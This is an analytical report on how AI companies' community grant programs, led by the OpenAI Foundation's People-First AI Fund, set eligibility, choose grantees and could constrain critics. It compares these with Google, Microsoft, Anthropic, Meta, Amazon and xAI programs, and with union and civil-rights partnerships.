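Suppose the office is also suing a state agency over a benefits system that runs on an OpenAI model. The published rules don't disqualify the office, and it could mention the lawsuit in its answer to the form's fifth question, which asked how a group was "using, exploring, or thinking about AI". But its director might hesitate to tell a funder that controls OpenAI about a case that could embarrass the company.

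A volunteer group of 60 residents is fighting a proposed data center. It raises $20,000 a year for yard signs and a lawyer, and a local environmental charity acts as its fiscal sponsor. The group fails three of the Foundation's rules because it is too small, has no charity status and is a sponsored project. Even if the Foundation waived all three, a grant of 10% of the group's yearly income would be only $2,000.

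The environmental charity could apply in its own name if its budget were large enough, but a land-use fight doesn't fit easily into support services, arts or journalism. The residents' best chance would be a grant through an intermediary. The Foundation says it wants people to "understand a decision that affects their neighborhood", so an intermediary could probably pay for public meetings about the data center. It would be harder for it to justify paying a lawyer to challenge the permit.

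Suppose an AI-accountability institute with 12 researchers and a $3 million budget tests AI products and publishes their failures. If it belongs to a university, it can't apply. If it is independent, its eligibility is less certain. The 2026 rule bars parts of "larger institutions" and includes think tanks among its examples, but it might not apply to a think tank that stands alone.

The institute would still have to show that it works directly with a community. It could apply under journalism, which in 2026 included groups that teach the public to navigate media "in a world with AI". It could then spend the unrestricted money on product testing. Applying would have been easier in 2025, when AI literacy and public understanding was its own category.

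All three groups might oppose an AI company, but the rules favor the legal aid office, whose main work has little to do with AI companies. That doesn't prove the Foundation wrote the rules to exclude critics. Its board can also make exceptions. The Manton Center would have been ineligible for the open call because it is part of Boston Children's Hospital, but the board gave it one of the board-directed grants, which totaled $9.5 million. The directors could do the same for an accountability institute at a university.

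Other funders set different rules. Humanity AI (2026) opened its $10 million call in September, later than planned, and invited projects that "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities". Its executive director, Beth Goldberg, said it was looking for a better future "with AI or without it", so applicants wouldn't have to feign interest in AI. But the call was limited to education, labor and the economy, and culture, and it favored open AI models over closed ones for projects that relied on AI. The data center group might struggle there too, unless it could present its fight as an economic one.

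### Who decided in 2026

The Foundation's 2026 call didn't identify who would review applications. One version of the applicant FAQ, which still had a placeholder for the portal link, gave the Foundation's board the final say over grant sizes. The final version left amounts to "the discretion of the OpenAI Foundation" (Ogar, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation People-First AI Fund 2026*).

The change may mean that the directors handed the decision to staff, or an editor may have shortened the sentence. Anna Makanju's civil-society staff probably managed the selection. In March the Foundation said it would recruit an executive director to oversee its grantmaking, according to WTOP. Either way, the board could overrule its employees.

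Regranting let other organizations choose some of the grantees. The American Journalism Project, for example, can make finer judgments about a local newsroom than the Foundation can. But the Foundation chose these intermediaries and required them to regrant the money within its three subjects. It also asked them who received their grants and how they picked those recipients, so it could assess their judgment before funding them.

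Intermediaries also could not receive unrestricted grants, unlike the groups the Foundation funded directly, and they had separate rules on how to use the money and report on it. A newsroom funded through an intermediary had some distance from OpenAI, but the intermediary answered to the Foundation more closely than a directly funded newsroom did.

### Lobbying, publicity and renewal

The 2026 FAQ did not mention lobbying, publicity or public criticism of OpenAI. The grant agreements don't appear to be public, but PICO California's director said its 2025 grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities. If the 2026 agreements are similar, a grantee could use the money to campaign for a law OpenAI opposes.

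Reporting duties were light. The Foundation said it might ask grantees to join occasional check-ins or share brief updates, and that it would give the winners more details later. Check-ins are harmless for most groups, but a group planning a campaign against OpenAI might not want to discuss its plans at one.

The Foundation called the grants one-time awards, told grantees not to expect more, and said it would mainly fund new organizations in 2026. That makes it harder for a group to hire permanent staff, but it may help the group stay independent, since a funder that has already paid and probably won't pay again has little leverage over it.

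The 10% limit helps for the same reason. A group can usually survive losing a donor that provides a tenth of its income, but not one that provides half.

Some grantees did win again, however. Groups that reapplied had to describe in up to 400 words how the earlier money had helped. The Foundation also said that a grant from this fund would not rule a group out of its other programs. Grantees therefore still had a reason to stay on good terms with the Foundation, particularly as its other programs grew much larger than this one.

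The Foundation also refused to give feedback on applications, which is understandable with thousands of applicants. But without feedback, a rejected group that had signed a petition against OpenAI could not tell whether the petition had hurt its chances.

### The directors

In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit had nine directors, Sam Altman and eight others whom OpenAI listed as independent, according to *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*. All the directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, also sat on the company's board.

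California required most of the company's directors to be independent, but this meant only that they were not employees and that the company's board judged them free of compromising interests. A director can pass that test and still sit on both boards, so the requirement limits executives' power without separating the people who give away money from the people who run the business.

Delaware required limited separation between the Foundation and the company. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, could not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The terms also gave the Foundation operational support from the company and access to its employees. That could save the Foundation money, but it also makes the Foundation more dependent on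 the business it is supposed to control.

The OpenAI Foundation added three directors in 2026. In July it appointed two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. It said their experience in philanthropy would strengthen its work. Vélez and his wife run a philanthropic platform in Latin America, and Vince serves on the boards of a New York hospital and a performing arts center.

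Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation said he would only observe its meetings, without a vote. The Foundation says he and Kolter are the two directors Delaware required who don't also sit on the company's board. He joined about seven weeks before the deadline. Everyone else serves on both boards, unless other directors have changed seats.

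The boards overlap so much that recusal, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, would be hard to use. For example, if a grantee that had sued OpenAI applied for another grant and every director with a seat on the company's board stepped aside, Kolter would have decided alone in 2025, and only he and Christiano could vote now. Both work on AI safety, and neither joined the board to evaluate grant applications from food banks and theaters.

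The states' other conditions don't fix this. The California Attorney General (2025) got OpenAI to agree that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions to the two states. The most important, in its view, is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. That rule doesn't cover community grants. CalMatters asked OpenAI for more details about safeguards for the Foundation's independence and got no response.

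Despite the overlap, the directors approved PICO's grant while PICO belonged to a coalition that opposed them. They may have known about the coalition and approved the grant anyway, which would be to their credit. But with 208 names to approve, they may not have considered PICO individually.

### Ranking the methods by the funder's control

The table runs from the method that leaves the funder the most control to the one that leaves it the least.

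| Method | Who picks the recipients | What the funder can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board pick | The funder's directors | Fund or reject anyone | The $9.5 million for health and journalism |
| Staff pick | Employees who answer to the directors | Overrule or replace the staff | None confirmed in the People-First AI Fund |
| Advised open call | Directors, after outsiders recommend groups | Write the rules, choose the advisers and ignore their advice | The 208 community grants of 2025 |
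| Regranting | An intermediary | Choose the intermediary, limit the subjects and stop paying | The 2026 grant to the American Journalism Project |
| Independent panel | People the funder can't remove, whose decisions are binding | Stop paying, unless a law or an endowment guarantees the money | Michigan's board for utility cases |

The directors make the final decision whether staff pick the candidates or outside reviewers recommend them from an open call. An open call gives the directors slightly less control, because the reviewers know whom they recommended and could complain if the directors dropped a critic from the list. A confidentiality agreement would remove most of that protection. OpenAI hasn't said whether its reviewers signed one.

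When a funder gives through a regranting intermediary, the intermediary's independence in choosing grantees depends partly on who else funds it. One with many donors can support a group that annoys one of them because it can survive losing that donor's money. But if most of its money comes from one foundation, it may be as cautious as that foundation's own staff, or more so, because it has to guess what would cause offense.

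The OpenAI Foundation could set up an independent panel without changing how it governs the company. It could put several years of grant money in a separate trust, let community organizations elect the panel, and give up the right to reject the panel's choices. The panel might still choose badly or favor friends, so it would need public scoring criteria and a rule that members leave the room when their organizations' applications are discussed.

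## Community grants from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and others

Other developers also give to community groups, but on different terms from the OpenAI Foundation's. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic mostly help nonprofits and schools learn to use AI, often the company's own products. Meta and Amazon make small cash grants in places where they build data centers, so recipients may live beside a project they or their neighbors oppose.

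### The main programs

| Program | Announced amount | What it gives | Recipients | Who chooses them | Public list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google.org AI Opportunity Fund (US) | $75 million | Cash for organizations that teach AI skills | Job-training and education groups | Google | Partial |
| Google.org Generative AI Accelerator (2025) | $30 million | Cash, cloud credits and staff help for AI projects | 20 organizations | Google, after an open call | Yes |
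| Microsoft Elevate | More than $4 billion over five years | Cash, technology and training for using AI | Schools, colleges and nonprofits | No information found | None found |
| Anthropic's Claude Corps | $150 million | Fellows for a year and $10,000, for using Claude | Up to 400 nonprofits | No information found | None found |
| Meta's data center grants (2026) | No total found for the year | Cash for technology, community and science-education projects | 328 grants to schools, nonprofits and others | Meta recommends, and the nonprofit ChangeX approves | Yes |
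| Amazon's Warren County fund | Nearly $250,000 | Cash for local projects | Local groups in Mississippi | No information found | Yes |

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, often pays one organization to train others. Google announced $10 million from its US fund for Project Evident, the Tech:NYC Foundation and several community foundations, which give nonprofits free AI courses and advice rather than money. The Austin Community Foundation received $1 million to train 20 nonprofits, or $50,000 per nonprofit.

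The accelerator gives more money to each group it picks. *Here's the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator* (Carter, 2025) names 20 organizations that would share $30 million, an average of $1.5 million each. One of them works with Upsolve, a debt-relief nonprofit that also won a grant from OpenAI. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) describes a newer $30 million Google.org program for AI in public services. Every applicant must have a government partner, which a legal aid office suing its state's benefits agency would have trouble finding.

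Outside the United States, Google.org also works through intermediaries. Google paid the Centre for Public Impact to run an open call for its €15 million European fund, which drew more than 400 applications, and 80 groups won funding. In November 2026 the Asian philanthropy network AVPN named 28 groups for a similar program, according to The Tribune's *AI Opportunity Fund Expands AI Skills Training Across Asia Pacific*. One of them, India's Pratham Education Foundation, will adapt Google's teaching materials but also train teachers to recognize when not to rely on AI.

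In April 2026, Google promised $10 million to train 40,000 manufacturing workers. The money went to the Manufacturing Institute, an affiliate of the industry's main trade association, so an employers' group controls the training.

Microsoft (2025) announced Elevate as the successor to its philanthropy division. Elevate combines donations, technical support and sales to schools, colleges and nonprofits, so a school may get free training from the same unit that sells it software. Microsoft (2025) also promised cash grants in Washington, its home state, to help teachers use AI.

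Anthropic mainly offers nonprofits a discount of up to 75% on its team and enterprise plans, according to NonProfit PRO's *Claude for Nonprofits Launches With Sector Discounts, Data Connectors and Training*. A group that accepts the discount becomes a customer. Anthropic also offers a free course and has tested Claude with more than 60 groups funded by three antipoverty charities. Its largest program, Claude Corps, will place 1,000 coaches in nonprofits for a year (Fortune, 2026).

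None of these programs appears to offer unrestricted cash, as OpenAI's community fund does.

### Why the totals can't be added up

The same money can appear in several announcements. The San Francisco Foundation's *Google.org Announces $2M to SFF to Provide local Nonprofits with AI Skills* reported a grant that seems to be part of the $10 million for nonprofits, which is part of the $75 million US fund. If so, adding the three announced amounts would count the $2 million three times.

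The San Francisco Foundation, one of OpenAI's most prominent critics, helped lead the campaign against the company's restructuring. It has also taken money from Google, a competing developer. Google's grant was for training, and nothing suggests that it paid for the campaign, but it is much easier for a group to oppose its funder's competitor than to oppose the funder itself.

The totals also cover different periods. Microsoft's $4 billion is spread over five years, or $800 million a year. Google.org's largest figures go back to 2004. According to the *2025 Google.org Impact Report* (2025), Google.org and Google's employees have given nearly $6 billion in funding since then, a little under $300 million a year. Google.org has also donated more than $18 billion in products, including advertising, office software and AI tools.

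Donated products make up three-quarters of Google.org's combined total. Companies usually value donated software at the price customers pay, though providing one more free account costs them very little. The donation is worth the full price to a charity that would otherwise have bought the software, but much less to one that wouldn't.

Microsoft's total is harder to interpret because no breakdown between cash and technology has been found. TechRadar's *Microsoft is spending $4 billion to push AI in schools* described it all as cash, while GeekWire correctly reported that it included donated cloud and AI services. Microsoft will give $400 million a year in cash if cash makes up half the total, but only $80 million if it makes up a tenth.

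Anthropic pledged $150 million for Claude Corps, which will place fellows at nonprofits. Each fellow will earn $85,000 plus benefits and each host will receive $10,000, according to The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge*. The program will start with 100 fellows, and Anthropic intends to expand it to 1,000 fellows at as many as 400 nonprofits.

| Part of the $150 million | Calculation at full size | Amount | Share |
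|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows' salaries | 1,000 × $85,000 | $85 million | 57% |
| Cash grants to hosts | 400 × $10,000 | $4 million | 3% |
| Everything else | The remainder | $61 million | 41% |

The rest presumably covers benefits, training and the cost of running the program. Hosts will also get free Claude credits, according to Ground News' *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*, but it isn't clear whether the $150 million includes them.

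Hosts receive more than the cash grants. A nonprofit with the average of two and a half fellows would get more than $200,000 worth of their time, which could greatly help a group that has never had technical staff. But Anthropic trains the fellows in Claude and places them to help nonprofits use AI. Only about $4 million of the $150 million would go to the hosts in cash.

### Grants near data centers

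Meta has made grants near its data centers since 2011, according to its *Expanding Our Data Center Community Action Grants Program* (2025). Meta (2026) reports having given more than $94 million to 3,700 projects so far, an average of about $25,000 each. It awarded 328 grants across 27 data center regions in 2026, which would total roughly $8 million at that average.

*Meta delivers on data center investment pledge with 13 grants* (Felts, 2026) notes that Meta didn't break out its 2026 award totals. The Kansas City area had received 69 grants since 2022, worth more than $1.5 million in total and about $22,000 on average. Most of the projects Meta highlighted in 2026 involve technology. A school foundation in Ohio will train teachers in AI, and the Louisiana 4-H Foundation will use drones and smart boards to teach young people about agricultural careers.

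The rules are public, in ChangeX's *Meta Data Center Community Action Grants Program Terms*. Both organizations review applications, Meta recommends the winners, and ChangeX approves and pays them. Several of the rules would matter to a group that objected to a data center:

- The program excludes 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, as well as organizations that "promote or support specific political ideologies, doctrines, candidates or issues".
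- Recipients may spend the money only on the project they proposed, and may not use it to influence legislation, even indirectly.
- Meta and ChangeX can stop funding a project if its progress doesn't satisfy them.
- If Meta asks, recipients must sign a document that lets it use their names in its marketing, and they can't change the wording.

Bans on lobbying with grant money are common. The rule on "issues" is less common because it applies to the whole organization, not just the grant. Meta could read the rule broadly enough to exclude a charity that campaigned about groundwater, even if the charity wanted the money for a children's science fair. The terms don't define "issue" and leave the interpretation to Meta and ChangeX.

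Meta's *Community Action Grants*, which sets out the rules for 2022, had the same exclusion, so Meta didn't write it in response to the recent fights over AI data centers. That year, a committee of Meta employees reviewed the applications. The current terms also cap what a recipient can win in a dispute over the grant at €10, but they don't appear to stop it from suing Meta over a data center's noise or water use.

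Amazon has similar funds. In Warren County, Mississippi, where it plans a $3 billion data center campus, Amazon gave nearly $250,000 to local groups, including a workforce program and a youth symposium. For its fund in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, Amazon had ChangeX review the applications. The recipients Amazon listed include a library's garden club and a miniature park where children learn traffic safety. Amazon describes each fund as part of its commitment to build data centers in the area. Its cloud business, AWS, also runs a national program, the Imagine Grant, which includes up to $20,000 in AWS credit.

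### Holly Ridge, Louisiana

Richland Parish, in northeast Louisiana, joined Meta's program for the 2026 round. Meta is building Hyperion, its largest data center, across the road from homes in Holly Ridge, an unincorporated community in the parish. The company announced a $10 billion project in December 2024 and has since committed more than $50 billion, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

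Meta presents the project as a great success for the parish. In July 2026, Meta (2026) said it had supported every public school there, either through the grant program or with a direct gift. It also said tax revenue from the project had helped pay teachers annual bonuses of up to $50,000, which the school superintendent called "life-altering for our teachers". In another post, Meta (2026) announced $5 million for scholarships at a community college and equipment for the sheriff and the Holly Ridge fire district. In *One Year In* (2025), Meta had promised $300,000 for parks and landmarks in the parish's three towns.

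People who live beside the site gave a very different account in WWNO's *The community around Meta’s data center has questions. We’re looking for answers* (2026). A handful of neighbors met in February at the home of Diane Cobb, who is 82 and has lived there since 1961. They wanted to know why their water sometimes turned brown, why the power went out without notice, sometimes for days, and why everyone seemed to be getting sicker. Dump trucks drove past the elementary school and their porches. "Nobody told us anything," Cobb said of the months before the digging began.

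The data center has brought both benefits and harms to the wider parish. *Meta's $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos* (Goldman, 2026) describes a couple whose taco business was thriving on orders from construction crews, and a mother of two in nearby Monroe who received an eviction notice after paying her rent one day late. A sign outside her mobile home park welcomed Meta workers. Meta told Goldman it had invested more than $300 million in roads, water and other local infrastructure, and local officials argued that the area had few other prospects.

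Nobody has yet shown that the construction caused the brown water or the illnesses. The nearest state air monitor is 30 miles away. The Gulf States Newsroom, a group of public radio stations, was recruiting residents to help it test the air, water and dust. The Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, supports the newsroom's public health coverage, so residents had journalists with outside funding helping them gather evidence.

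Cobb's neighbors might have been able to ask Meta for a grant to buy air monitors. Meta's program pays for technology that benefits a community, and unlike OpenAI's fund, it accepts fiscally sponsored groups. But Meta would have helped decide whether to pay for evidence against its own contractors. Even if the monitors had found dangerous dust levels, the neighbors could not have used the grant to campaign for a parish ordinance limiting truck traffic.

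A grant could also help Meta answer its critics. Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* describes how Meta uses local social media accounts to promote its grants and feature nearby businesses. A school whose staff disagreed about Hyperion could appear in Meta's publicity because it accepted a robotics grant.

It isn't clear that the grants have kept the parish quiet. Cobb said the neighbors who stayed home from her meeting had asked, "What's the point?", which sounds more like resignation than gratitude. There is also no sign that any grantee in the parish has opposed the project, or that Meta has punished one for doing so.

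Jobs, contracts and taxes give people much stronger reasons to support Hyperion than Meta's grants do. Louisiana Economic Development put Meta's direct giving in the parish at just over $1 million, about 0.002% of the project's cost. The state's tax breaks for the project are worth more than $3 billion, according to TechRadar. One teacher's bonus can be twice the size of an average Meta grant. A teacher who campaigned to stop the expansion would risk that bonus, even if her school had never applied to Meta for anything.

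### xAI's gifts and a public fund in Memphis

xAI doesn't appear to have a community grant program, but it has made one-off gifts in Memphis, the home of its Colossus supercomputers. WREG reported that the company had picked up litter and was paying for repairs at four schools. Elon Musk's foundation also helped the Boys and Girls Clubs reopen at two high schools, according to The Daily Memphian's *XAI could tackle some MSCS building upgrades* (2025).

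State representative Justin Pearson, whose constituents live near the first site, rejected the idea that gifts could make up for pollution from the gas turbines that powered it. "Our lungs and our lives are not for sale," he told Musk Watch. In 2021, Pearson helped residents of the Boxtown neighborhood defeat a planned oil pipeline, Fortune (2025) reported.

Memphis is also using xAI's money without letting xAI choose the recipients. The city put $3.2 million of the company's taxes into a fund for neighborhoods near Colossus, according to Teslarati's *Memphis to use xAI taxes for neighborhood improvements*. LaGrone reported in *Memphis advisory board finalizes 11 community priorities for $3 million AI fund* that the board recommended, among other things, $1 million for home repairs, mold removal and better indoor air. The recommendations still needed the City Council's approval.

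xAI can't cut off a neighborhood group because it dislikes what the group says about the turbines. But the fund would presumably shrink if xAI left Memphis, which gives the city a reason to keep the company happy. And a family with asthma could get help with the air inside its house, but the board's plan for home repairs wouldn't pay for a lawsuit over the air outside.

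## Developer money in unions, parents' groups and civil-rights groups

The legal aid and organizing groups with People-First grants mostly oppose landlords, employers and public agencies. Some other recipients of developer money represent people whose interests conflict with a developer's. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has pushed hard against its funders while taking their money. By contrast, OpenAI funded a California coalition that promoted a child-safety measure the company had backed.

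| Recipient or partner | Developer | Year | What the developer provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Federation of Teachers | Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025 | About $23 million for teacher training |
| AFL-CIO | Microsoft | 2023 | Neutrality in union organizing, information about AI, and joint policy work |
| Leadership Conference Education Fund, with nine other groups | Google | 2023 | Part of a $20 million program of research and debate |
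| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI | 2026 | Reportedly all of its funding |

### The teachers' academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union with nearly 1.9 million members, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, which aims to train 400,000 educators over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Gecker (2025), *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*. Anthropic's share covered only the first year, according to CBS News' *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy*.

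Randi Weingarten, the president of AFT, said she had approached the companies because nobody else was helping. The union's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) calls the partnership "strategic necessity, not blind trust" and says the union endorses no company.

Teachers design and lead the courses, and the union owns the materials. At a workshop in San Antonio, teachers tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two tools made for schools. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). Outsiders have had trouble checking her claim. A critical compilation, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), complained that neither the contracts nor a full account of the money was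 public.

The companies can gain a lot without influencing the curriculum. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) promised educators priority access to the company's technology and help connecting AI tools to schools' learning systems. The union expects the trained teachers to reach more than 7.2 million students, or about $3.20 of developer money per student. Teachers who practice with several companies' products may well prefer a competitor's, but all the companies benefit if more teachers use AI.

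Ordinary members had little say at the start. AFT president Randi Weingarten signed the agreement with OpenAI's Sam Altman on June 10, 2025. The union's executive council formally endorsed the academy six weeks later, in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*.

In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis and Monaco, 2025), two chapter leaders in the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the New York City affiliate that houses the academy, objected to the lack of input from members. They didn't ask the union to return the money, but they wanted the courses to cover racial bias, the low-paid workers who help train AI, and the water and electricity that data centers use. Otherwise, they feared, the academy could become "a rubber stamp for tech companies".

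### The union's positions since it took the money

In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on digital tutors and other AI tools for elementary school students, and on companion chatbots for anyone under 16. She also wanted a tax on large technology companies, and federal research and teacher training that didn't depend on AI developers.

Delegates to the union's convention backed the plan in July. They voted to seek AI protections in labor contracts and a tax on AI developers, according to Sparks's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026). The AI resolution, printed in AFT's *2026 Committee Reports, Volume One* (2026), also called for limits on data centers' emissions and water use. It proposed AI research free of industry funding, but also promised to promote the industry-funded academy as "trusted" and "educator-led".

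Some members thought the money had already done damage. In a rival resolution, they complained of "thinly veiled sales pitches" and argued that the union's closeness to AI companies made it "harder to demand strict regulations". They wanted the union to seek a block on AI use until those regulations passed. A convention committee recommended the main resolution instead, so the rival would not get its own vote if delegates approved the main one. Delegates could therefore support strict rules for AI companies without voting on whether the union was too close to those companies.

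The UFT has also taken a position that could cost the academy's funders business. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, supports New York City's one-year ban on student use of AI in elementary schools, middle schools and most high schools.

The AFT clearly represents identifiable people against its funders. Its members elect the delegates who set its policy, and during the grant it has lobbied for taxes and bans that would hurt AI companies. The companies could close the academy by withdrawing their money, but the union would survive. The $23 million comes to about $2.40 per member per year, so members could replace it through dues if they thought the academy was worth the cost.

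The union's positions don't all protect its funders' business, because the proposed tax would apply however the companies made their money. A skeptic can still point out that the union mainly wants to keep AI away from children, while the academy teaches adults to use it, so the companies can lose sales of AI tutors for elementary schools and still gain hundreds of thousands of teachers as users.

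### Bargaining with the largest funder

The union also used its position to negotiate with Microsoft, which supplies more than half of the academy's announced funding. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to privacy and safety rules for its AI products in schools (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). The union was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten had said in May that the companies were slow to accept the standards because they would have to change their products.

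The agreement, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), bars Microsoft from training AI models on students' or educators' data, with a narrow exception for safety and security. Microsoft must report suspected data breaches within 72 hours and may not give students chatbots that encourage emotional dependence.

A school district can request these protections at any time. Fortune (2026) reported that the district can enforce them once they are in its Microsoft contract. It can then end the contract over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or seek damages. The academy can also enforce Microsoft's commitments, and the union can revoke the company's status as a participant.

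Weingarten called the agreement "iron-clad", but Microsoft kept some important exceptions:

- The rules cover AI products designed mainly for education. If a district licenses a general workplace assistant, its data may fall outside them.
- Microsoft can use technical data to improve its products after removing details that identify people.
- The union can't revoke Microsoft's status just because a repair is unfinished, provided the company is working on it diligently.
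- Before naming Microsoft in a public statement about a revocation, the union must normally give the company five business days to comment.
- The agreement lasts two years, and both sides must agree to renew it.

The terms on lawsuits could put the union and Microsoft on the same side. If a school district or a user sues the union over one of Microsoft's educational products, Microsoft will pay for the defense and any damages, as long as the union lets it control the case. So if a parent sued the union over harm to a child, Microsoft could be running the union's defense. The union can decline that help, and it can still ask a court to stop Microsoft from misusing students' data.

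The agreement's research requirement comes much closer to arm's-length funding. Within a year, Microsoft must pay for a study of how well school AI products serve different groups of students. The academy or an independent university will choose the researchers, who will control the questions, methods and publication. Microsoft can't remove them or suppress their findings. Most of the academy's announced funding comes from Microsoft, so it would be safer for an independent university to choose the researchers.

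Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, complained that the deal avoids the question of whether schools should use AI products for students at all (Common Dreams). His criticism of the contract is fair, but the AFT had already taken a position on that question for elementary schools, and it presented the agreement as an addition to New York City's restrictions.

The National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union, took much less from Microsoft, $325,000, to develop online AI courses for its members. It also kept control of the training and required that it include tools from several companies.

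### Paying for training or for a fight

The companies gave the AFT money for training, and the union's other income has to pay for most of the work that threatens their interests. In St. Paul, Minnesota, an AFT affiliate recently won language on AI in its labor contract. To win such language, a union needs negotiators and lawyers to bargain with a school district, which may be the AI company's customer. The contract can keep a product out of classrooms even though the company takes no part in the talks.

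A training grant can indirectly help pay for bargaining. If a union planned to spend $200,000 of its dues on AI courses and a developer paid for them instead, the union could use that money to hire a lawyer. The grant would free no money if the union had never planned to offer the courses, and running them might take staff away from organizing. Weingarten's comment that nobody else was helping suggests that the AFT would have struggled to build an academy this large alone, so the grant probably freed much less than $23 million for other work.

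The academy doesn't fit neatly on either side of this line. The AFT said the academy would host "policy labs" as well as courses, and the academy is a party to the privacy agreement with Microsoft. Some developer money may therefore have helped the union negotiate with a developer. But that is very different from a grant to sue Microsoft or campaign for a tax on it, and none of the three companies has announced such a grant.

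### Microsoft's promise to the AFL-CIO

In December 2023, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States, announced a partnership. Microsoft said it had three goals: to inform labor leaders about AI, to bring workers' views into its development, and to shape public policy on workers' skills and needs. Microsoft also agreed to a neutrality framework for future organizing by AFL-CIO unions, which could be more useful to workers than training.

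Neutrality generally means an employer doesn't campaign against a union while its employees decide whether to join. Microsoft already had such an agreement with the Communications Workers of America for video game workers at Activision and ZeniMax. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler summarized the company's position as "if workers want to organize, we shouldn't stand in their way" (Allen Smith, 2023, *Microsoft Will Be Neutral if Workers Try to Unionize in AI Era*).

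A union inside Microsoft could bargain over how the company used AI to assign work or replace staff. Its members would fund it, so Microsoft couldn't get rid of it by declining to renew a grant. Federal labor law generally forbids a company to pay a union that represents its own workers, because the company could buy off the people bargaining against it. That ban doesn't normally cover a union whose members use the company's products but don't work for it.

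The neutrality promise helps only people who work for Microsoft. A call center worker at another company who is replaced by Microsoft's AI would have to rely on the partnership's policy work. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft and AFL-CIO strike deal over AI, labor neutrality*, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO planned to support policies that would give workers skills and economic support. Microsoft can easily back more training for displaced workers, but it has less reason to back a law that lets workers veto the software.

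GeekWire described the deal as part of Microsoft's public campaign to set itself apart from its rivals on AI and labor. The AFL-CIO could still get something valuable from a company that wanted good publicity, as the AFT later did.

The AFL-CIO partnership also led to the teachers' academy. The AFT and Microsoft held joint symposiums over the next two summers, but Weingarten said in the AFT announcement of the academy that these "never reached critical mass". The academy is evidence that the partnership had practical results, but it gives little indication of whether neutrality helped anyone form a union.

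The AFL-CIO already represents identifiable workers through unions with elected leaders. Microsoft's promise could strengthen those unions where Microsoft is the employer, but it commits the company to little where other employers buy its AI.

### Google's Digital Futures Project

In September 2023, Google pledged $20 million for the Digital Futures Project, which would support researchers studying AI, hold meetings and encourage debate on public policy (Axios' *Google pledges $20 million for responsible AI fund* (2023)). It later announced another $15 million for think tanks and academic institutions (Google's *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*).

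Google's *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* lists the first ten recipients, most of which were research organizations such as the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the R Street Institute. The Leadership Conference Education Fund stands out because it is the research and education arm of a large coalition of civil-rights groups.

The coalition's member groups represent people who could have serious complaints about a developer. For example, a Black job applicant rejected by an automated hiring system might want a lawyer to challenge the employer and the company that built the system. Google's program didn't pay for lawyers or organizing. It could still have helped the applicant indirectly, because research on discriminatory software can be used as evidence in a lawsuit or to support a new law.

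The grant shows that Google was willing to fund a group with close ties to potential opponents, but not that it would pay for their opposition.

### Rival ballot measures in California

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and lobbies on children's use of technology, at first opposed OpenAI. It co-sponsored a California bill to protect children from AI chatbots, and lobbyists for OpenAI and technology industry groups fought it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

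Common Sense and OpenAI then planned competing ballot measures. OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense's included new bans on what AI systems children could use, CalMatters (2026) reported. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated Common Sense's measure without persuading anyone to vote against it. If 56% of voters had approved Common Sense's measure and 58% had approved OpenAI's, OpenAI's weaker protections would have taken effect.

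In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate or verify users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children, and barred companies from sharing children's data without a parent's consent (Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026)). Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure, which would also have prevented chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependence. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called the compromise the strongest youth AI safety measure in the country's history (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026)).

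Steyer had a reasonable case for compromise. The governor had already vetoed his group's bill, and a ballot fight against OpenAI would have been expensive and easy to lose. The threat of a tougher measure also seems to have pushed OpenAI to go further than a proposal that mostly restated the law.

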